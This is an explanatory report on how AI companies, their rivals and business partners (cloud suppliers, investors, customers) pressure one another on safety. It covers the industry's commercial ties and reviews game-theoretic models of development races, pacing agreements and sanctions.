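# How AI companies and their business partners check one another's conduct

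## What peer pressure between AI companies is and how it works

Peer pressure between AI companies occurs when rivals and business partners, rather than the state, reward or penalize a company for its conduct. For example, a cloud supplier might threaten to cut off a careless developer, a rival might publish a damaging test of the developer's model, or a customer might spend its money elsewhere because of a safety failure.

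Developers of advanced AI also push one another toward less caution. A company that takes its time over safety expects to fall behind one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Peer pressure in favour of caution has to outweigh this incentive, which is usually called race dynamics. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and said that even a laboratory that sincerely wants to be responsible faces others who can cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up.

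### Rivals that are also partners

Frontier AI companies are developers whose models are at or near the strongest in existence. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was Elon Musk's xAI until his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, it is now OpenAI's closest competitor, and the two compete for business customers, cloud distribution and investors. They also compete for staff, with pay packages that keep growing.

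An AI developer's partners are the firms that have contracts with it as investors, cloud suppliers, distributors, customers or insurers. Cloud suppliers matter most because they provide compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. Several of the biggest partners also build competing models.

Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic and uses their models in its apps. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that Microsoft received a 27 percent stake in OpenAI in October 2025, and that OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies loosened the arrangement in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keeps a licence to its models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI may sell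 through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that three months later Microsoft was moving some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

Google is also both a competitor and a business partner of Anthropic. Its Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's Claude, but it supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, sells Claude to its own cloud customers, uses Anthropic's models itself and owns about 14 percent of the company. Amazon has similar ties to Anthropic, and since February 2026 it has also had a large cloud partnership with OpenAI. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for compute ahead of Anthropic's (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic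 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic but has very little say in how the company behaves. Its shares came with no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, confirms that strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of nonvoting stock.

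Any leverage these investors have comes from money and compute. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google has promised up to $20 billion in further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. The conditions it describes concern revenue and compute capacity, not safety. Releasing money as revenue rises, if anything, rewards Anthropic for moving faster. Anthropic has in turn promised minimum spending whether or not it uses the capacity: at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, more than $114 billion with Google through July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. It can leave those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

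Anthropic's most unusual tie is with SpaceXAI, which owns a competing laboratory. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* called the two companies "frenemies". After further deals, Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI computing capacity through 2029.

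### Four channels

Pressure can reach a company by contract, by public criticism, through a joint standard or through a competitive signal.

Contracts are the most direct form of pressure. A partner can write conditions into an agreement, enforce them, or refuse to renew, and the other company loses money, compute or a route to its customers. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes posts in which Musk, who had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, reserved a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison commented that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, which made the deal a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk's posts are not contract terms, though, and the exit that Zinner found in the prospectus is more ordinary. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027.

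A rival or partner can publicly criticize a company by saying that its conduct is dangerous or by publishing test results showing this. The criticism damages the company's reputation and may then lose it customers and recruits. The critic does not have to be hostile. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, limited to models already on the market.

A joint standard is a set of rules that several companies adopt together, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities. Members spend time and money complying, and a company that refuses or falls short loses standing with everyone who expects companies to meet the standard.

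The fourth channel, the competitive signal, needs no agreement. A company makes known what it will do if a rival does the same, for instance that it will hold back a risky model for as long as the rival does. If the rival ignores the signal, it loses that restraint and has to race against the first company. The statements that leading American companies made in September 2026 about slowing down are examples. An older one is OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise is too vague for a rival to plan around because, as Felstead objects, the charter never defines such a project or says how close it must be.

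### What has to hold for pressure to work

Peer pressure through any channel works only if someone can see a company's risky conduct, someone has a reason to respond, and the response harms the company more than the conduct benefits it. Existing ties between AI companies meet these conditions unevenly.

Peer pressure depends on companies being able to see one another's conduct, but training and internal testing happen out of view. Cloud suppliers learn something about their customers. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs. But how much compute a customer uses reveals little about whether it skipped a safety test. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester with continuing access similar to an employee's, is much better placed to find out. Anthropic is giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit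 that evaluates frontier models, and peers could respond to whatever such a team makes public.

Outsiders struggle to see even the commercial ties between AI companies and their partners. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its counterparties' 2026 filings and counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four of them.

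Business partners have less reason to respond to a developer's conduct than it seems, because punishing the developer usually hurts them too. By a rough comparison using Cape Fear Advisors' figures, Anthropic's yearly commitment to SpaceX equals about 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, so carrying out Musk's threat would cost SpaceX a great deal. The equivalent figure for Amazon is 1.5 percent, and it could probably bear the lost sales. But Amazon also values its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion on its books, and anything that badly damaged Anthropic would make them worth less. Rivals, by contrast, gain when a competitor stumbles, so they have a reason to criticise it whether or not the criticism is fair, and customers know this.

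Anthropic looks financially vulnerable to losing customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time while its compute bills stay fixed, and about 80 percent of its revenue reportedly comes from business products. Losing many customers at once would quickly hurt it. The contract terms don't show whether business customers would leave over a safety lapse, as opposed to a price rise or a better model elsewhere.

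### A two-firm example

A simple game theory model shows why the third condition matters so much, and why meeting it may still not be enough. Two firms each choose between being careful and rushing. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1, because they share the market as before but run more risk. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful firm gets 0. These numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

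| What the two firms do | Payoffs without pressure | Payoffs when a careful firm can impose a cost of 2 on a rusher |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One rushes, one is careful | Rusher 4, careful firm 0 | Rusher 2, careful firm 0 |
| Both rush | 1 each | 1 each |

Without peer pressure, each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm is careful, rushing gives a payoff of 4 and care gives 3. If the other firm rushes, rushing gives 1 and care gives 0. Both firms therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each firm would gain by breaking its own. Formal race models add more firms, unequal starting positions and uncertainty about who is ahead, but this simple example already contains the basic problem.

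Many people inside the industry describe their position this way. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", accepting that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". These employees are well placed to judge how the race feels, but their belief is weaker evidence of what companies would gain or lose by slowing down. A company that does not want to slow down also has an obvious reason to claim that it can't.

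If a careful firm imposes a penalty of 2 on a rival that rushes, through any of the four channels, a firm that rushes alone gets 4 − 2 = 2. That is less than the 3 it would get if both firms stayed careful. Staying careful together is now stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Any penalty above 1 is enough, since without a penalty a firm gains only 1 by rushing while its rival stays careful.

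But it is also stable for both firms to rush. If the other firm rushes, care still yields 0 and rushing yields 1, because no careful firm is left to apply the pressure. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each firm wants to be careful if it expects the other to be, and to rush if it doesn't. Suppose a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Care then yields 3*p* on average and rushing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better only when *p* is above one half. A heavier penalty for rushing lowers that threshold, though never to zero. If the penalty is *c* instead of 2, the threshold is 1/*c*, so a penalty of 4 would persuade a firm that gave its rival only slightly better than a one-in-four chance of being careful.

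This is roughly the attitude that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read into Anthropic's prospectus in October 2026. On his reading, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. In a prisoner's dilemma, that condition would be close to an excuse, since the company would rush even if everyone else slowed down. In an assurance game, the condition can be sincere, and a rival can help by making its own caution believable.

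The example overstates the strength of peer pressure by assuming that the careful firm can punish a rusher without lowering its own payoff. A careful firm facing a rusher already gets 0. If punishing would reduce that further and the two firms meet only once, the careful firm has no reason to punish. Its rival can predict this, so the threat no longer deters rushing and the firms are back in the prisoner's dilemma. This is a numerical example of the second condition.

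Partners such as cloud suppliers and large customers could in principle apply pressure even when every developer is rushing, which rivals can't do, because these partners aren't competing in the race. If a partner took 2 from the payoff of any firm that rushed, two rushing firms would get −1 each and a firm that switched to care would get 0, so care would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. However, the real partners include Google and Microsoft, which are in the race themselves, and investors whose terms reward growth. Axios notes that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China, and a Chinese developer that rents no American compute has little to lose from an American supplier's disapproval.

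### The kinds of evidence

Game theory can show what follows from a given set of payoffs, but not what the payoffs are. Experiments in which people or language models play a development race test whether players behave as the theory predicts, though the points or small sums at stake are nothing like a company's stakes. Published safety policies record what a company has promised and when it may set those promises aside, but not what it does when a rival pulls ahead. Older industries provide decades of results, including accident records, from businesses whose dangers and competitors were unlike those of AI. The most direct evidence comes from individual cases in which a company faced pressure and either changed course or didn't, but there are few of these, and a company that changes course usually has several reasons at once. Competition law limits what companies may do together, and Felstead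 argues that it deters them even from cooperation that courts would probably allow.

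## Models of why competing developers cut safety

The payoffs in the two-firm example were invented. Researchers have built fuller models that derive the payoffs from features of the race, such as how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions and how likely a disaster then becomes. These models help identify which features make developers cut safety, and so what rivals and partners would have to change by applying pressure.

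### A race for one prize

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk.

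A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from cutting safety is ε*se*/µ. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

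With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. Two teams that are only half as hostile take full precautions. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because it widens the differences in capability so much that skipping precautions seldom decides who wins.

Knowledge of capabilities changes these results, as the paper's formulas show:

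| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks because they can't expect to win otherwise. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. If the teams are fully hostile to one another and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Any more caution would let the second team overtake it by taking almost no precautions.

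Complete ignorance of capabilities is therefore never more dangerous than knowledge of them, but whether teams should publish their capabilities or keep them secret depends on the other parameters. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

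### When rushing spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out their best choice as the teams in the previous model do. A race lasts *W* rounds. Each round pays a benefit *b*, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses all its earnings. There is also some chance each round that others discover its conduct, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

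If the race is short and the prize is large, only *s* and *p* matter. In units of the prize per round, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each, so both do better if both are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*)*s*, and the safe one gets nothing. Safe conduct spreads only if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of the two types, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

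If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

- Below a 33 percent chance of a setback, speed is worth the risk. Developers rush and all earn more by it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. With five developers in each race, it extends to 94 percent.
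- Above 78 percent, the danger is great enough that safe conduct spreads without outside help.

Both games from the two-firm example occur inside the dilemma zone. At a setback risk of 60 percent, two safe developers get 0.5 each and a lone rusher gets 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, the lone rusher gets only 0.45, so nobody gains by rushing against a safe rival. Unsafe conduct still spreads because a developer gets nothing if it is the only safe one. A developer would have to be about 82 percent sure that its rival would be safe before safety became the better choice.

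Han and colleagues also modeled developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. In short races, this threat of retaliation doesn't change either threshold, because the final prize far outweighs anything a developer loses along the way by rushing. This suggests that peer pressure may not work in such races if it consists only of threatening to rush in return.

In very long races, the per-round income matters more than the final prize, and developers can be more cautious than is best for them as a group. With the paper's payoffs and no chance that unsafe conduct is discovered, developers who copy their opponents can hold out against unsafe ones once the setback risk passes 25 percent, although the group would earn more by rushing until the risk reaches 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but they measure welfare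 by the developers' average payoff. In an extension, a setback also hurts the careful rival, which leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged, but the model still includes no losses for people outside the race. If the public bears part of the damage, speed is worth the risk in fewer cases than these thresholds suggest.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies choose safety in this kind of situation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company "cooperates" in their sense if it keeps its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level, and it can do so while still competing on research. Let its payoff be *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate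 with probability *q*, it should cooperate when

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Each of the five factors changes one term:

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *q* rises | A rival is open about its intentions and actions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A careful company that falls behind still keeps safety-minded customers |
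| Low advantage | *c* falls | A company that cuts corners alone has to pay for the harm |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Regulators fine every company that underinvests in safety |

Trust alone isn't enough, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company does better by defecting at any level of trust *q*. Once the payoff from mutual care, *a*, exceeds the payoff from defecting against a careful rival, *c*, further improvements in the payoffs reduce how much trust a company needs to cooperate. In the two-firm example with a penalty of 2, adding 1 to the payoff from mutual care lowers the required trust from one half to one third.

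In these terms, a careful rival's sanctions lower only *c*, while a cloud supplier or large customer could lower *d* as well.

### Uncertainty about rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states in which luck also matters. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance at decisiveness 1, 65 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 20.

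More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is then more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Racers who learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The paper predicts low decisiveness early in a new field and high decisiveness near the end of a race. If AI companies can now reliably improve their models by using more compute, publishing capabilities may do more harm than it would have ten years ago, though nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

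The paper illustrates the mechanism with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles faster. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the paper includes only one case for each combination of information and distance between rivals, which is too few to test the theory.

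In another version of the model, the losers' work can also cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Competitors then generally take fewer precautions, since each controls a smaller part of the total risk. This version seems closer to AI development, where every frontier company trains and releases powerful models.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state can, in each period, deploy the strongest version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait and perhaps learn more. Because states can wait, a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. Two evenly matched states can each hope to win later with a technology they understand better. A state that is somewhat behind may see rushing as its only chance to win, and it rushes if hostility is high and its technology is good enough. The leader may then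 rush as well, partly to finish before the other side causes a disaster. If hostility is lower, or the state that is behind is too weak to win by rushing, a close race is more dangerous.

In their model, small improvements in safety can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low hostility, both sides always deploy their strongest version if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent they hold off, and if they draw level they deploy only the safer version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely. Large enough improvements reduce the total risk, and small ones are more likely to help when hostility is high.

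Companies also reveal information when they warn about danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a verified warning helps defenders but also suggests that the company has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. In the model, companies with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they lose the most when rivals chase them.

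Ding finds no proof that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is stronger evidence that companies respond to news of progress in general, since OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a company's voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk after its rival responds, provided the company's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This may not hold if the company also gets an outside reward for warning, which would presumably include good publicity.

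### How far the assumptions hold

The most pessimistic results depend on a single large prize, and it isn't clear that AI has one. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the first company's research and from how the market responds. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so its revenue looks more like Han's per-round income than a final prize. Even a perpetual race rewards speed when companies are close together. And if one system produced a sudden jump in capabilities, perhaps by speeding up AI research itself, the company that built it could gain a lead that ordinary competition wouldn't erode. Companies' conduct depends on whether they believe this could happen, so the single-prize models may describe their behaviour even if the belief is wrong.

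Real companies also choose more than once. Askell and colleagues say that one-shot games probably overstate the difficulty of the problem, since companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that firms able to keep adjusting their speed can sometimes restrain each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that players react strongly to their opponent's last move. Very fast progress would weaken this objection to one-shot models, because a company might get only one or two decisions that mattered.

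The assumption most open to challenge is that safety only slows a developer down, because safety can also help sell products. Customers may pay more for a system they trust, and a company that releases a dangerous one can lose its reputation or end up in court. This objection most weakens Armstrong and colleagues' result that rivalry alone drives precautions down to µ/(*en*). Suppose that sales to safety-minded customers offset half of what a team loses by being careful, so that its score is its capability minus half its safety. If the teams are fully hostile and have no knowledge of capabilities, and µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero with two teams, but only from 80 to 60 percent with five.

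Han's dilemma zone is harder to remove this way, because in a short race the faster developer takes the whole prize even if its advantage is small. If the extra sales reduced an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 1.2 times a safe one's, the zone would shift from between 33 and 78 percent to between 17 and 72 percent, but it would not shrink.

How much buyers reward safety depends on what they can see. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't inspect a complex model for dangerous flaws, and even its developer may struggle to. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Buyers are therefore likely to reward reliability they notice in daily use much more than precautions against rare disasters. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues think these companies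 avoid a similar race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure together make it expensive to sell unsafe products.

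## Models of when rivals can restrain each other

In the one-shot race models, developers choose how careful to be before they can see what their rivals do. In the short races that Han and colleagues modeled, developers can see what their rivals do and retaliate, but the final prize is so large that retaliation hardly matters. Rivals have a better chance of restraining each other if each can watch the other and change speed in response, and if each still has future profits to lose.

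### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the probability per unit of time (the hazard) may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

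Until then, a firm with capability *A* earns exp(α*A* − β*B*) when its rival has capability *B*. The firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of plans, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, their speed depends on where they stand:

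- If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance at speed *g*, which keeps them on it.
- If they are level and above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are so far above it that waiting would cost more than it saved, they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader holds back for it when that pays, sometimes after racing a little further first.

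Suppose, for example, that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, firms discount future profits at *r* = 0.15 a year, α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and *g* is 0.4. Both firms start on the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.04 a year without risk, which is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.04) = 9.1 years of current profit to each firm. If both race, profits grow at 0.10 a year but may end at any time, which is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), or 12.5 years at a hazard of 0.03 and 6.7 years at a hazard of 0.10. The two outcomes are worth the same at a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.06.

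These figures compare what the firms get when both do the same thing. They don't show whether a firm would stick to its plan when it could gain by changing it alone. A pair of plans that neither firm would change alone is an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for it:

- Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.06 here, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, or 0.12 here, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
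- Above 0.12, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs differ because each firm's progress harms the other. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's growth. A leader that slows down alone loses the same growth without that benefit, so slowing down is worthwhile for it only at a higher hazard.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more from a race than from pacing, so neither has a reason to press the other into a joint slowdown. At a hazard of 0.05, both would still choose to race, even though a race has a 39 percent chance of ending in disaster within ten years. Pressure to slow down would have to come from someone who bears losses that the firms ignore, such as the public or a customer. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms count some of those wider losses as their own.

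Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game like the one in the two-firm example. At a hazard of 0.10, both would prefer pacing, but each races if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, then races again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is 1.5 percent, so in a case like this even mild pressure from a customer or supplier could change the leader's choice.

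Firms can also support pacing if each threatens to race forever once either has raced. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then each firm's best reply to a rival that races. It sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Retaliation works here, unlike in Han's short races, because profits continue for as long as the firms survive and a firm that starts a race has to live through it. The model has no false alarms, but under this threat a company that misread a rival's progress would set off a permanent race.

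Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. If they are patient enough and the hazard is low enough (*r* + λ below α), some equilibria between the two cutoffs have the firms take turns at risky development and give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety research they start. At a hazard of 0.10 in the example above, level firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years, which means they are at most about one year of full-speed development ahead of it. Otherwise, they race. Companies that want to slow down together should therefore find it easier before they are far beyond what safety research can handle. Unlike the firms in the model, though, real companies don't always know where the threshold is.

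Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.03 and 0.06, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.05. But when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

### What rivals can see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new capability becomes public, profitable and dangerous only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can react, and the rival can't close that gap even if it races forever afterward. A firm therefore gains more by defecting when the lag is longer.

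Applying their formulas to the numbers above gives these results:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing only | None |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing | 1.6 years |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing | 8.8 years |
| 0.13 | 5.6 | 9.1 | Pacing only | No limit |

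A lag of six months would rule out pacing only at hazards between 0.06 and about 0.063, so secrecy matters little in this example unless the firms are almost indifferent between racing and pacing. But profits in the example grow by only 10 percent a year when both firms race. If every rate were ten times as high, which may be closer to the AI industry, the longest lags in the middle rows would shrink to about two months and ten months, so months of secret progress could decide whether pacing holds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal capabilities before release.

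This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams often took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities. The two models differ in when firms get information and what they can do with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns its position and then chooses its safety level once. A leader can use this information only to judge how cautious it can be without losing its lead, and nobody can respond to its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms get information while the race continues, so a firm that considers speeding up has to expect its rivals to respond.

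When a real company publishes a capability result, its rivals learn both whether it is keeping to an agreed pace and how close the race is. Which information affects them more probably depends on how much of the race remains. If one more training run could settle the race, a rival's response would come too late, and the one-shot models fit better. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows a race during the development phase but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

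Companies could also limit what they reveal. In Ding's model of safety warnings, adding a confidential reporting channel sharply reduces the chance that each public warning makes a rival speed up. An outside evaluator might similarly confirm that a company is keeping to a pace without publishing how its latest model performs.

Even news that a rival has slowed down can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of each other's stop after a random delay. Each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When news travels faster, a firm has more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But each firm also has more reason to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it learns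 that the other has stopped.

In the paper's example, a race has a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. Stopping on an agreed date is then an equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, stopping becomes possible again.

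A company that pauses can usually start again. This weakens its rival's temptation to wait, because the first company can resume racing if the rival doesn't pause too. The irreversible version of the model fits decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a research programme or cancelling a data centre.

### Sanctions, rewards and commitments

Responding to a defector by racing puts everyone in more danger, so punishing only the defector would be better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds such punishments to the short race with a large prize. A careful developer can slow down a rival that skipped precautions in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the media or the authorities or by refusing to collaborate with it, but doing so also slows the punisher somewhat.

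In the earlier example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Without punishment, careful conduct spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 78 percent. Suppose a punisher loses one unit of its own speed for each unit it takes from a rival. If punishers give up three quarters of their speed, which halves the rival's, the threshold falls to about 67 percent. If they are willing to stop both themselves and the rival, it falls to 33 percent, and punishers can beat careless developers throughout the dilemma zone. This punishment works even though it also stops the punisher, because punishers rarely have to use it on each other. Two punishers can share the prize safely, while a careless developer that meets one gets nothing.

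Han and colleagues find that this success can be temporary. Once careless developers have disappeared, a careful firm that never punishes does just as well as one that would. As these free riders become common, careless developers can return, and the cycle repeats. A rival's criticism also works differently from the punishment in the model. The criticized company may lose customers or recruits without its research slowing, and the criticism would then have little effect in a race for one large prize.

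Punishment can be excessive when it slows a rival much more than the punisher. If a cautious developer slows from 1 to 0.7 in order to cut a careless rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the cautious developer wins the race. Caution then spreads even where the risk of a setback is below 33 percent and developers would jointly earn more by rushing. Han and colleagues count this as a loss, though the public may benefit from it.

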